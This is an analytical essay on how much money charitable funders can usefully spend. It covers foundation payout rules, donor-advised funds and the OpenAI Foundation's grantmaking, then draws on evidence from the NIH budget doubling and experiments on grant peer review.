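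A 5% payout suits a foundation that wants to last forever. Michigan foundations earned an average of 5.28% a year after inflation between 1973 and 2015, so paying out 5% would have kept their capital roughly level, while paying out 6% would have slowly reduced it. Binfarè and Zimmerschied cite a 1989 study in which 98% of foundations had no scheduled closing date. They also found that foundations moved into riskier investments when interest rates fell, and that those spending close to the minimum were especially likely to do so. Those foundations seem to have wanted returns high enough to cover the payout without using up their capital.

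Living donors set up eight of the ten foundations with the highest payout rates on Seitz's list. Seitz argues that these donors keep adding money, so their foundations can spend more than 5% without worrying about running out. Living donors may also approve unusual grants faster than boards of trustees do, which would produce the same pattern.

Large foundations have also spent much more when their assets grew. The median foundation among Seitz's 40 paid out $400 million in 2022, up from just over $200 million in 2018. The Ford Foundation went from $660 million in 2019 to $1.07 billion in 2021. Staff time can't have been a hard limit for them, though they may have coped by making larger grants to organisations they already knew. Binfarè and Zimmerschied found that foundations raised their spending rates after natural disasters in their home states, which also suggests some spare capacity.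 Disaster relief is easier to fund than a new research field, since relief charities already exist and the need is obvious.

Payout rates still can't prove why a foundation limits its spending. Any foundation that would otherwise pay out less than 5% has to raise its payout to meet the legal minimum, whatever its reason for holding back. A foundation that could properly judge only enough proposals to spend 3% might renew old grants to make up the rest. Another foundation's board might refuse every risky proposal and fund safe ones instead. Both tax returns would look like that of a foundation that wants to last forever.

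Foundations also hire to fit their budgets. One that plans to pay out 5% hires enough grantmakers for that, and would have too few if it suddenly decided to pay out 10%. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative Foundation received $5 billion between 2016 and 2018 but gave little away in its first few years. It then hired more staff, and its payout rate reached 7.1% in 2022. Someone who saw only its early filings might have thought it was choosing to give later.

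### The dispute over donor-advised funds

Donor-advised funds have no minimum payout for each account, and their public records are much less detailed. In July 2026, Asterisk, which receives money from Coefficient Giving, hosted a discussion between Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving and Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist and longtime critic of large-scale philanthropy.

Reich called donor-advised funds "a scandal", partly because the charity that holds an account earns fees while the money stays there, which gives it a reason to keep the money. Reich said wealth advisers were already marketing the accounts to Anthropic employees. Many of them are young and work full-time, so they may well put the money in an account until they decide what to do with it. Wealth managers in Silicon Valley call this delay "the pause".

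Berger thought other parts of the tax system mattered more, such as the rule that lets people give away shares without paying tax on the gain. Donor-advised funds hold about $300 billion, roughly half a year of American giving. Berger's impression was that they pay out around 20% a year, far more than private foundations do. Reich accepted an overall rate of 15% to 20% but objected that the industry doesn't publish figures for individual accounts. Some donors empty their accounts within a few years, while others leave the money there for a lifetime.

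A charity's overall payout rate can hide inactive accounts. Imagine two charities that each hold ten accounts of $10 million. At one, every donor gives away $2 million in a year. At the other, two donors give away everything and eight give nothing. Both charities report a payout rate of 20%, even though 80% of the second charity's money was in accounts that gave nothing.

Philanthropy Roundtable, citing a study of accounts from 2017 to 2020, reports a median payout rate above 11% and averages of 15% to 30%. If that median describes individual accounts, the typical account pays out about twice as fast as the typical private foundation, which supports Berger. But a median well below the average is also consistent with Reich's view that a few accounts pay out quickly and many slowly, and neither figure shows how many accounts pay nothing. The roughly $60 billion that Ransohoff expects from Anthropic's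 employees would produce $12 billion in grants at a payout rate of 20% a year, but $6.6 billion at 11%.

Foundations can also meet their own payout minimum by giving to donor-advised funds. Binfarè and Zimmerschied found that private foundations gave nearly $3 billion to these funds between 2010 and 2020, and gave a larger share in years when their investments did well. This suggests that some foundations used the funds to put off decisions about money they had to pay out. The sums are small relative to total foundation giving, so they can't change the overall pattern much.

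### Staff per dollar

In Reich's experience, wealthy people in Silicon Valley want to give highly effectively, spend all the money during their lifetimes, and avoid employing a large staff. Reich thinks they can usually have only two of the three. A small staff must either give up careful selection or leave most of the money unspent.

Good data on staff per dollar would help test this, but the closest broad measure is administrative cost. Philanthropy Roundtable calculated that administration averaged 13.9% of expenses at the fifteen largest foundations in 2021. Earlier studies found medians of 13.5% in 2004 and 16.3% in 2006, so administrative spending has roughly kept pace with giving. Because these costs include much besides grantmakers' time, the ratio can't show whether a foundation has enough people able to judge research.

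In the Asterisk conversation, Berger described $40 billion a year as about five Gates Foundations, which implies about $8 billion a year for Gates, and said Coefficient Giving was about a tenth the size of Gates in 2025. Reich said Coefficient Giving had 180 staff and Gates had "one or two thousand." Coefficient Giving therefore gives away roughly $4.4 million a year per employee, and Gates roughly $4 million to $8 million. At those rates, giving away $40 billion a year would take 5,000 to 10,000 people.

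As a solution, Reich suggests that donors give their money to organisations such as Coefficient Giving, which can choose grants for many donors at once. Donors can then keep their own staffs small, but the organisation still has to hire. Berger also expects far less than half of the new AI money to follow the advice of existing funders, partly because the OpenAI Foundation will make its own choices.

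Another option is GiveDirectly, which Reich recommends as a baseline for donors who don't know where else to give. A donor with almost no staff could send it a large sum quickly and be fairly confident of doing some good. Emerging research areas rarely have an organisation like that, so it is harder to give quickly and effectively there with a small staff.

### The OpenAI Foundation's record

The OpenAI Foundation has more assets than any foundation on Seitz's list, but the 5% rule doesn't apply to it because it is legally a public charity. At the end of 2025, the foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to a New York Times report on its latest tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Ransohoff estimates that the shares alone were worth about $220 billion by May.

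| Date | Grants or promises | Share of stake |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About $41 million granted to more than 200 organisations | 0.02% of $167 billion |
| October 2025 | $25 billion promised, with no time frame | 11% of $220 billion |
| March 2026 | At least $1 billion promised over the next year | 0.45% of $220 billion |
| Eight months to early December 2026 | $1 billion in grants approved, several hundred million dollars paid | 0.45% of $220 billion approved |

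The last row comes from 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same filing. If approved grants count, the foundation has kept its $1 billion promise several months early. Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the $1 billion would include early spending towards the foundation's $25 billion promise. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion promise would take at least 25 years to fulfil.

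Some of the money is going to research. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets that no single institution has enough reason to pay for, including open data on how the body absorbs potential drugs. Other grants are easier to make at scale. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), 163 local nonprofits will share $50 million in unrestricted gifts, an average of about $307,000 each. The Rockefeller Foundation has also announced a $50 million partnership with the OpenAI Foundation to improve city services.

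Berger suspects that the OpenAI Foundation will eventually become a private foundation. With $167 billion, it would then have to pay out roughly $8 billion a year. It might also have to sell shares, because the 1969 Act limits private foundations to 20% of a company's voting stock and the foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI. Reich pointed out that the foundation could legally have met its $1 billion promise by moving money into a donor-advised fund, though Berger doubted that it would.

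The foundation's wealth is mostly in shares, and it started 2025 with only about $14 million on hand. Selling a very large number of shares could lower the value of the rest. These constraints better explain why it doesn't spend $8 billion a year than why it stops at $1 billion, which would require selling less than half a percent of its stake.

The staff is also new. Taylor named the heads of the two main programmes in March, when the board was still looking for an executive director. One of them, Jacob Trefethen, had overseen more than $500 million in grants at Coefficient Giving, so part of the foundation's expertise came from an existing funder. In August the OpenAI Foundation described its team as "still small" and advertised more than 20 jobs, including a head of grant operations. A payout of $8 billion would need one or two thousand people at the Gates Foundation's ratio of staff to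 spending.

Beaty reports that OpenAI's nonprofit granted $7.6 million in 2024, and the foundation's approvals this year are more than 130 times as large. Given that growth, a payout rate below 1% in its first full year with this wealth is weak evidence of a decision to hoard, especially since the Chan Zuckerberg foundation also began slowly. The same rate in 2029, with a full staff and shares it could sell, would be much harder to excuse. Even then, the $25 billion would not be overdue, because the foundation has never given a date for it.

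## What happened when biomedical research budgets rose quickly

Between 1998 and 2003, the US Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of biomedical research. The doubling is a useful test of how much extra money researchers can absorb, because foundations rarely increase their giving to one field so much so quickly, and public agencies keep better records of who applied for grants and who received them.

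Much of what happened could happen to a foundation too. Scientists take just as long to train no matter who funds them, they respond to pay, and they can be left without support when a funder stops expanding. But NIH started with tens of thousands of trained scientists and existing panels to judge their proposals, which an emerging area lacks. A small field may still grow faster in percentage terms, because it can recruit people from much larger neighbouring fields. NIH also has to spend each year's budget within the year, while a foundation can save money it can't yet use well.

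### Five years of growth

*What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) gives the fullest account of what happened when NIH's budget rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion. After adjusting for consumer price inflation, the increase was 76%, compared with 40% over the whole previous decade. The rise surprised biomedical scientists, according to *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*, so few people could have trained in advance to take advantage of it.

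The figures below are for R01 grants and their equivalents, which pay for a scientist's own project and usually determine whether the scientist can run a laboratory. The totals combine Freeman and Van Reenen's figures for first-time and experienced applicants.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20,483 | 24,702 | 29,221 |
| Awards | 6,266 | 7,450 | 6,061 |
| Success rate, all applicants | 30.6% | 30.2% | 20.7% |
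| Success rate, first-time applicants | 21.3% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Success rate, experienced applicants | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

While NIH's budget doubled, applications rose by 21% and awards by 19%, so the success rate hardly changed. NIH had no shortage of applicants, but the stable success rate doesn't prove that the additional proposals were as good as the earlier ones, since an agency can keep funding 30% of applications even if their quality falls.

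The number of awards also grew much more slowly than the budget, partly because NIH made each grant larger. A larger grant might pay for a more ambitious project or for the same project at a higher cost.

Most of the new workers were postdocs, who have doctorates and hold temporary jobs in a senior scientist's laboratory. Their number rose quickly, while the number of scientists running laboratories barely changed. Many of the additional postdocs were born abroad, and about half of those had also earned their doctorates abroad. The United States could therefore expand its research workforce faster than its own universities could train people. A field that no university teaches cannot recruit trained researchers from abroad in this way.

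It is hard to show that the doubling produced more science. Freeman and Van Reenen cite a count in which American biomedical publications kept growing at about the same rate after 1999. Biology and medicine also didn't increase their share of American scientific articles between 1995 and 2005, despite their larger share of the basic research budget. But nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the doubling, and paper counts don't measure quality.

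### When growth stopped

NIH's budget grew by 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, then stayed flat for two years. By 2007, its purchasing power was 6.6% lower than in 2004 when adjusted for consumer prices, and 10.9% lower when adjusted for biomedical research prices. This cut was modest compared with the earlier rise, but NIH still made fewer new R01 awards in 2006 than in 1998, when its budget was about half as large.

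Larger grants explain some of this. Earlier promises probably explain much of the rest, because a grant that lasts several years uses up part of each later budget. Suppose a funder makes four-year grants that each cost $1 million a year, and its budget suddenly doubles from $100 million to $200 million:

| Year | Budget | Owed to earlier grants | New grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | $100 million | $75 million | 25 |
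| 1 | $200 million | $75 million | 125 |
| 2 | $200 million | $175 million | 25 |
| 3 | $200 million | $175 million | 25 |
| 4 | $200 million | $175 million | 25 |
| 5 | $200 million | $75 million | 125 |

A scientist who applies in year 2 has no better chance of funding than before the budget doubled, and a worse one if the boom attracted more applicants. The funder could instead make 50 new grants every year. Its spending would rise from $125 million in the first year to $200 million in the fourth, leaving $150 million unspent along the way. A foundation could save that money, although NIH couldn't have. Based on its tax returns for those years, the foundation would appear to be failing to scale, even though it was expanding sensibly.

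Scientists responded to the shortage by writing more proposals. Between 2003 and 2006, the number of applications reviewers had to judge for each NIH award rose from 3.3 to 4.8. Among successful first-time applicants, the share who won with their original proposal fell from 61% in 1998 to 49% in 2003 and 28% in 2007. The others had to revise and resubmit, which could delay a project by a year. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, their shorter account in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Freeman and Van Reenen suggest that this competition may also have pushed scientists towards safer questions.

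Much of the harm fell on people who had entered the field during the boom. In the 1970s about three-quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen thought that at most 20% to 30% of the larger group in the 2000s could expect academic research positions. Young doctors were discouraged too. Applications for one NIH award that gives clinicians time to learn research grew until 2003 and then fell by a third, according to *NIH research funding and early career physician scientists*.

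Some of young scientists' problems had causes other than the doubling. The average age of a first-time R01 winner rose from 37.3 in the mid-1980s to 42.9 in 2005, and the share of grants going to people aged 35 or under fell from 22% in 1980 to 3% in 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen attribute both trends mainly to a laboratory system in which senior scientists win the grants and younger ones work for them. They criticize NIH for not using the new money from the doubling to change that system.

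### How much of the money goes into pay

When research funding grows faster than the number of scientists, employers compete for the scientists who already exist. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used US survey data to measure the effect on pay. Salaries make up most research and development spending, and the supply of scientists responds only weakly to higher pay, so pay rose significantly when the government spent more. The rise was especially large for people in defence-related work, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. Private companies then had to pay more for the same people, which reduced the research they could afford.

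Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of the effect of research spending may be 30% to 50% too high. If so, higher pay accounts for about a quarter to a third of the apparent effect. Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) reported that "most" of the money went into higher salaries, a stronger claim than Goolsbee's summary makes.

An invented field shows how to split a rise in funding between higher prices and more research. It employs 400 scientists at $150,000 each, a pay bill of $60 million. Donors add $30 million a year, all of it for pay. The result depends on the *elasticity of supply*, the percentage by which the number of scientists grows when pay rises by 1%:

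> growth in spending = growth in pay × growth in the number of scientists

| | Elasticity of 0.5 (soon after the rise) | Elasticity of 2 (after years of training) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per scientist | $197,000 | $172,000 |
| Scientists | 458 | 524 |
| Split of the 50% rise | 1.31 × 1.145 | 1.145 × 1.31 |
| Extra research, valued at the old pay | $8.7 million | $18.6 million |

Soon after the rise, $30 million a year buys less than $9 million worth of extra research. If the supply of researchers eventually becomes more responsive, the same amount buys more than twice as much. Some of the early pay rises may also help attract those who arrive later.

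The NIH doubling seems to have raised research prices less than Goolsbee's work would suggest. NIH's budget grew by 76% after adjusting for consumer prices and by 66% after adjusting for research prices, so the extra inflation in research prices used up about 13% of the gain. Even that may overstate the effect of the doubling, because research prices kept outpacing general inflation after the doubling ended, until 2012, according to *National Institutes of Health research project grant inflation 1998 to 2021*. Postdocs arriving from abroad probably helped hold pay down.

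There is also evidence against Goolsbee's point about private research. The National Interest's *Note to Trump* quotes a study of industries in wealthy countries and firms in France, which used changes in defence spending to isolate the effect of public money. A 10% rise in government-funded research led to 4.3% more private research, and the firms hired more researchers rather than just paying them more. The supply of researchers may have been tighter in the American defence industry that Goolsbee studied, where the government was buying very specific skills.

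### Paying scientists to change direction

A funder building a new field can also recruit scientists from other fields. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) provides the best estimate of how much this costs. NIH usually lets scientists propose their own topics, but it sometimes sets money aside for a topic and issues a "request for applications", such as one for new tools to study the microbes in the human body. NIH staff told Myers that they often use these requests to fill gaps where NIH has no active grants, which is similar to a foundation's active grantmaking.

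Myers paired each request with about 140,000 scientists who might have answered it, for just over 20 million pairs in total. An algorithm measured how similar the request's text was to the scientist's earlier papers, giving extra weight to rare topics that appeared in both. Myers then estimated how this similarity and the money on offer affected the chance that the scientist would apply. Requests offering more money also attract more competitors, which makes money look less attractive than it is, so Myers estimated the competition each scientist would have expected and adjusted for it.

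Only about one in 1,800 pairings of a scientist with a funding opportunity led to an application. Myers's main result is that getting a scientist to move by one standard deviation of topic similarity takes a fourfold increase in expected funding. The abstract of the 2018 working paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year. In Myers's robustness checks, a typical difference in similarity changed the chance of applying three to nine times as much as a typical difference in money.

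One standard deviation is a small change in research topic. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A very similar next project would test a dengue vaccine in the same species, while one a standard deviation further away would test a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. If that change requires four times the funding, persuading a virologist to study wild animal welfare could be extremely expensive, though Myers didn't measure anything so distant and the cost may not rise in proportion to the distance.

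The result is less discouraging for a foundation for three reasons. First, the estimate describes a typical scientist, but a new field might need only fifty people and can recruit those who are already curious. Second, "expected" funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. If scientists respond to both in the same way, a funder could offer the fourfold increase by guaranteeing an ordinary grant to someone who would normally have a one-in-four chance. Third, the scientists who answered NIH's requests may have been productive enough to more than cover the extra cost, although Myers's estimates of productivity are much less precise.

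Researchers who switch fields may have to give up equipment, knowledge and taste they have built up, and a single instrument often costs more than $100,000. Someone who hasn't yet chosen a speciality has less to give up. For a new field, fellowships for doctoral students will therefore often be cheaper than large grants to professors, but they take longer to produce independent researchers.

### Did the recent cuts free researchers?

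The disruption of American research funding since early 2025 might have made recruitment easier. Grant Witness, a watchdog, estimates that nearly 5,800 NIH grants have been terminated, frozen or disrupted since March 2025. The Wall Street Journal (2026) reports that, according to the government, NIH still provided $27.17 billion in the year to September 2025, slightly more than the year before.

NIH also began paying for several years of many grants upfront, according to AAMC's *Multiyear Funding of NIH Research Grants* (2026). In the four-year example above, each new grant would cost $4 million at the start instead of $1 million, so the same money would support far fewer new projects. AAMC's *Tracking NIH Awards in FY 2026* (2026) reports that NIH made 6,224 new and competing awards from October 2025 to June 2026, 22% fewer than in the same months two years earlier.

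The number of scientists leading NIH grants fell from 52,137 in 2024 to 50,043 in 2025, the first fall in a decade, according to a Yale-led study reported in CIDRAP's *In 2025, the number of NIH-backed PIs and fellows declined* (2026). The loss of about 2,100 is a net figure: more scientists than that lost grants, and others replaced some of them. Supporting 2,100 scientists at an illustrative $500,000 a year each would cost about $1 billion a year, roughly what the OpenAI Foundation promised to grant across all its programmes in a year.

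Younger researchers are probably the easiest to recruit and the first to leave. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdocs in biomedicine soon after the disruption began. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier, and the share likely to stay in the United States fell by 21 points. Respondents were stating their intentions at an alarming time, and many may not have left. *Critical Shortfall in NIH Support for Medical Physics Research* (2026) notes that established scientists often have several grants and can manage for a while after losing one, but new scientists usually depend on their first R01 to start a laboratory.

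Existing science foundations have helped on a much smaller scale. Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* describes a fellowship programme growing from 5 places to as many as 20, and a foundation that gives $11 million a year in total. Applications to foundations were rising. An article in Stanford Social Innovation Review proposed emergency grants of at least $100,000, or grants that laboratories would repay if their federal money arrived. A foundation with billions to spend on biomedicine in 2026 can't easily blame a shortage of trained people if it fails to spend the money, although it would still need someone to choose among them.

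A foundation in a different field would gain less. The scientists Myers studied could fall back on NIH's ordinary grant competitions, and if those become less rewarding, it should take less money to persuade scientists to change direction. A vaccine researcher might now accept an offer to work on a neglected virus that they would have refused in 2023, but they are much less likely to become an AI safety researcher. None of these studies followed individual scientists from a lost grant to a foundation-funded job, so the number who made that move is unknown.

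### What steady money can change

Freeman and Van Reenen argue that a funder should aim for a lasting number of active researchers rather than a target for spending. They borrow a model that economists use for factories:

> researchers this year = new researchers + researchers who stayed from last year

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, 5% leave each year, and its funders want 1,500. To reach that number in five years, the field must take in about 160 people a year. Once it has 1,500 researchers, it needs only 75 new people a year to replace those who leave, so more than half the places for newcomers disappear even though nobody has cut the budget. If the growth takes fifteen years, the field takes in about 97 people a year, and the later drop to 75 is much smaller.

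Fast growth is also less efficient than slow growth. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that disruption rises more than proportionately, so that opening five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. If disruption rises with the square of the number opened at once, opening five together causes 25 units of disruption, while opening one a year for five years causes a total of 5. Studies of company research support the assumption, but no one can tell from the NIH records how much science a slower doubling would have produced. A donor who expects the money to be useless in five years might reasonably accept the extra disruption.

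Money spent during a boom can also leave a field larger afterwards. According to *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding*, about 60,000 people applied for NIH project grants in the five years to 2003, and almost 90,000 applied in the five years to 2015. The number who won grants stayed at about 27,500, and NIH's budget lost 22% of its purchasing power between 2003 and 2015. The budget doubling can't explain all the extra applicants, since universities kept training scientists and harder competition encouraged more people to apply. Still, NIH had far more potential recipients than it could fund, so there would have been less of a shortage of recipients during a later budget increase than during the first.

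Public research money seems to pay off very well over longer periods. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) studied significant changes in the budgets of five American agencies since the Second World War. They found that extra non-defence funding led to more innovation and higher business productivity in the long run, with returns of 140% to 210%. That makes the flat publication counts after 1999 look less damning, because a few years may have been too short to judge.

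A field therefore can't expand its capacity much within a year or two, except by hiring people from elsewhere. NIH applications grew by about a fifth over five years of very fast spending growth. In a model of AI safety, Chuzeville assumes growth of about 50% every year from 2028, which is possible for a small field that can hire from a huge computing industry but would be extraordinary in biomedicine. How much money a field can use also depends on who receives it. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham estimate that dividing current research budgets better among existing scientists would raise output as much as increasing those budgets by roughly 40%, though they found it hard to predict which scientists should get more.

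Foundations can make longer promises than Congress, which sets budgets one year at a time. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a little to each grant for universities to keep in a reserve, so that laboratories can survive when growth slows. A foundation could hold such a reserve itself and tell researchers about it. A student considering five years of training in a new field has more reason to trust a funder that has set aside ten years of salaries than one that has announced a very large budget for next year.

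## Experiments on the people who judge proposals

NIH could spend its doubled budget partly because it already had panels of scientists to read the extra applications. A foundation in a new field has to find its evaluators first, and each hour they spend on one proposal delays the next. Using more evaluators, or more of each one's time, is worth the delay only if it leads to better choices. Most of the evidence on whether it does comes from public funders of biomedical research, which have let researchers study their reviewers' scores for decades.

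### How far reviewers agree

An NIH application usually goes to about three scientists, who score it from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor) before a panel discusses it. Pier, Brauer and colleagues copied this process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018). The reviewers showed no agreement about the applications' quality, in either their scores or their written comments. An application's score seemed to depend more on who read it than on the research it proposed.

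*Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), a university news report, adds that each reviewer was consistent from one proposal to the next, but two reviewers who listed the same number of weaknesses could give very different scores. The same team had found earlier that discussion widened the differences between panels.

NIH had eventually funded all of these projects, some at once and the others after revision. The result therefore shows only that the reviewers failed to tell great proposals from good ones. The experiment didn't test whether they could spot a hopeless one.

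Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, had 412 scientists each score three of 48 NIH proposals, which gave about 26 reviews per proposal. They measured *reliability*, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. Averaging three reviews gave a reliability of only 0.2, and it would take twelve to reach 0.5. A standard formula shows how reliability grows with the number of reviewers:

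> reliability of the average = *n* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

where *n* is the number of reviews and *r* is the reliability of a single one. The NIH results imply that *r* is about 0.077. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, started from 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found values from 0.18 to 0.29. The table applies the formula to the NIH figure and to the largest of the four, the Research Council of Norway:

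| Reviews per proposal | NIH proposals (*r* = 0.077) | Research Council of Norway (*r* = 0.23) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 24 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

The Norwegian figures are probably higher partly because those funders' reviewers saw every application, including weak ones. Even so, the four funders used 3 to 5 reviewers per application and would need 8 to 14 to reach 0.75, the usual standard for "good" reliability.

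Adding reviewers seems to help more than asking each reviewer for more effort. Hesselberg and colleagues found 6% less disagreement among reviewers who had to examine an application in depth. Specialists in the applicant's subject disagreed 15% more than other reviewers, perhaps because they noticed more things to argue about. Replacing or retraining harsh reviewers would do little, because correcting every score for the reviewer's usual harshness would cut disagreement by only about 1.5%. Some disagreement is useful, because two specialists can each see a real flaw that the other missed.

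Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, estimated how much disagreement among panel members affects which proposals get funded. They took the scores that Australian panels of 7 to 13 members had given 2,705 medical proposals, and redrew each panel's scores at random, as if slightly different people had attended. Of the 620 proposals that had been funded, 59% were rejected in some of the redraws. Of all the proposals, 9% were always funded, 61% never were, and 29% were funded in some redraws but not others. The true share of proposals whose funding depends on who attends may be higher, because panel members hear the same colleague present each proposal and so their scores aren't independent. Graves and colleagues expected two separate panels to differ more than their redrawn ones did.

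### Whether scores predict results

Reviewers who disagree this much might still pick the better work on average. Li and Agha (2015), annotated in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*, linked 137,215 NIH grants from 1980 to 2008 to the papers and patents that followed. They compared grants from the same field and year whose applicants had similar records. Grants with scores about ten percentile points worse had 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations and 22% fewer papers among the most cited 0.1%. The reviewers apparently learned something from the proposals that they couldn't have learned from the applicants' CVs.

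*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the top 20%, because NIH by then seldom funded proposals with worse scores. Within this group, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. If NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, a project that would end up in the more heavily cited half would have had a 58% chance of funding, compared with 50% if NIH had chosen at random. Of the projects with a perfect percentile score, 17% produced no citations.

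The two findings are compatible. In the reanalysis, grants with a score ten points better received about 96 more citations on average, which is about a third of the 291 that the average grant in the full dataset received. But grants with the same score typically differed from the average for that score by about 600 citations. Following the scores therefore benefits a funder that makes thousands of grants, but a funder that makes ten would hardly notice the difference.

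Fang and colleagues also suspected that part of the correlation was coincidental, because citations per paper rose as NIH became more selective. That objection applies less to Li and Agha, who compared grants within the same year. Neither team could observe what the rejected proposals would have produced.

About 1% of the grants in the original study had scores in the worse half of all applications, and NIH's program officers had funded them out of order. Among these grants, worse scores were associated with more citations. The officers may have known something the panels didn't, but they made such exceptions very rarely, so it isn't clear that they would choose as well if they made them often.

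### Whether more review is worth the delay

Suppose a foundation's evaluators have time for 300 reviews a year. It funds the best-scoring fifth of the proposals it judges. An average proposal does 1 unit of good, and the standard deviation is half a unit. If reliability is the same as in the NIH experiment, and if the evaluators' collective opinion tracks real value, the results are roughly:

| | Three reviews each | Twelve reviews each |
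|---|---|---|
| Proposals judged | 100 | 25 |
| Grants made | 20 | 5 |
| Good done per grant | 1.31 | 1.50 |
| Total good done | 26 | 7.5 |

The extra reviews improve the average grant by 14% but cut the number of grants by three-quarters. A foundation with money to spare loses far more from making fewer grants than it gains from making better ones. Even if it could afford only five grants, it would do almost as well by funding the top five of 100 lightly reviewed proposals, which would average about 1.46. A new field may not have 100 proposals, though. Fast Grants made a similar choice during the pandemic by keeping its reviews very short.

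A public agency faces a different choice because it is short of money and can call on many reviewers. Graves and colleagues estimated that panels of 11 members would cost an extra A$18,541, or 3% of the average grant, for each additional decision that was unlikely to change by chance. They thought this was probably worth paying.

Applicants bear most of the cost of such a competition. In Australia they bore 85% of the nearly A$48 million total, and the typical applicant spent 22 working days on a proposal. At that rate, applicants together spent about 96 working days for every grant the funder made. In a small field, that time comes from the researchers the money is supposed to support.

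Funders can also find evaluators by having applicants review one another's proposals. *Applicants as reviewers*, published in September 2026, compared this system with an ordinary panel for 140 proposals. Each proposal got about ten reviews from other applicants, while the panel shortlisted 70 and reviewed each of those twice. The average scores were nearly the same, at 5.8 and 5.9, but the two methods may still have favoured different proposals. Applicants took 76 minutes per review and panel members took 39. The applicants' reviews took 1,763 hours in total, about six times the 279 hours the panel spent on shortlisting, reviews and its meeting. The system therefore saves time for the funder's own evaluators but takes more of the field's time overall.

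It does solve the problem of outside experts refusing to review. Academics are often reluctant to review grant proposals, according to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026). Each refusal delays a decision without producing a review. If half of those invited declined, a funder that wanted 12 reviews would have to send 24 invitations. In a field with 50 qualified people, it would have almost no one new to invite after two proposals.

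### Novelty, risk and real doubts about quality

Adding evaluators can reduce the effect of their individual quirks, but not of mistakes they all share. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) looked for such mistakes in a medical school's competition for research ideas about endocrine disease. They gave each of 142 evaluators 15 proposals, chosen at random from 150. Applicants and evaluators didn't know each other's identities.

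Evaluators scored proposals close to their own speciality about 1.1 points lower, on a ten-point scale, than more distant evaluators did. The most novel proposals lost a similar amount, although a little novelty raised a proposal's score.

The experiment gives stronger evidence about expertise than about novelty, because the researchers could randomize who read a proposal but not how novel it was. They acknowledge that highly novel proposals may be worse on average. In a working paper, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues reported that doubts about feasibility could explain less than half of the novelty penalty. The unequal-blame model doesn't explain the rest very well, because the evaluators were anonymous.

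The same experiment gives a reason not to simply add more evaluators. Boudreau and colleagues found signs that the closest experts ranked proposals more meaningfully than a larger, less expert group did, especially near the top. Using only the closest experts would have moved the average proposal more than 30 places in the ranking of 150.

Other experiments suggest that much of reviewers' caution is about specific risks. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, 605 participants scored a strong simulated proposal. Each also scored a version with a risky approach, a risky investigator or both. Lower scores are better:

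| Version | Overall | Innovation | Approach | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.95 | 2.08 | 2.26 | 1.57 |
| Risky approach | 3.49 | 2.33 | 4.33 | 1.89 |
| Risky investigator | 2.78 | 2.05 | 2.44 | 3.93 |
| Both | 4.03 | 2.50 | 4.73 | 4.20 |

Participants gave lower scores to the part of the proposal that had become risky and left the innovation score almost unchanged. They seem to have doubted that the project would work but thought no less of the idea. This doubt still greatly lowered the overall score. *Peer review* (2022), another experiment with mock reviews, likewise found that a proposal's risks predicted its score more strongly than its strengths did.

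Whether this caution is excessive depends on what risky projects achieve. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied 103,164 periods of NIH funding between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways, using the papers that came out of each grant, and compared renewal rates for the riskiest and safest tenths:

| Sign of risk | Renewal rate of riskiest tenth | Relative fall |
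|---|---|---|
| Results were extremely good or bad | 9.5 points lower | 20.5% |
| Work disrupted earlier research | 11.1 points lower | 24.4% |
| Investigator moved away from earlier work | 6.9 points lower | 15.2% |
| Topic differed from what others studied | 4.0 points lower | 9.5% |

More novel NIH grants, unlike riskier ones, were renewed at higher rates. This may not conflict with the apparently opposite finding by Boudreau and colleagues, because every grant in the NIH data had already won funding once. If panels are hard on novel proposals the first time, the few they fund may be unusually good.

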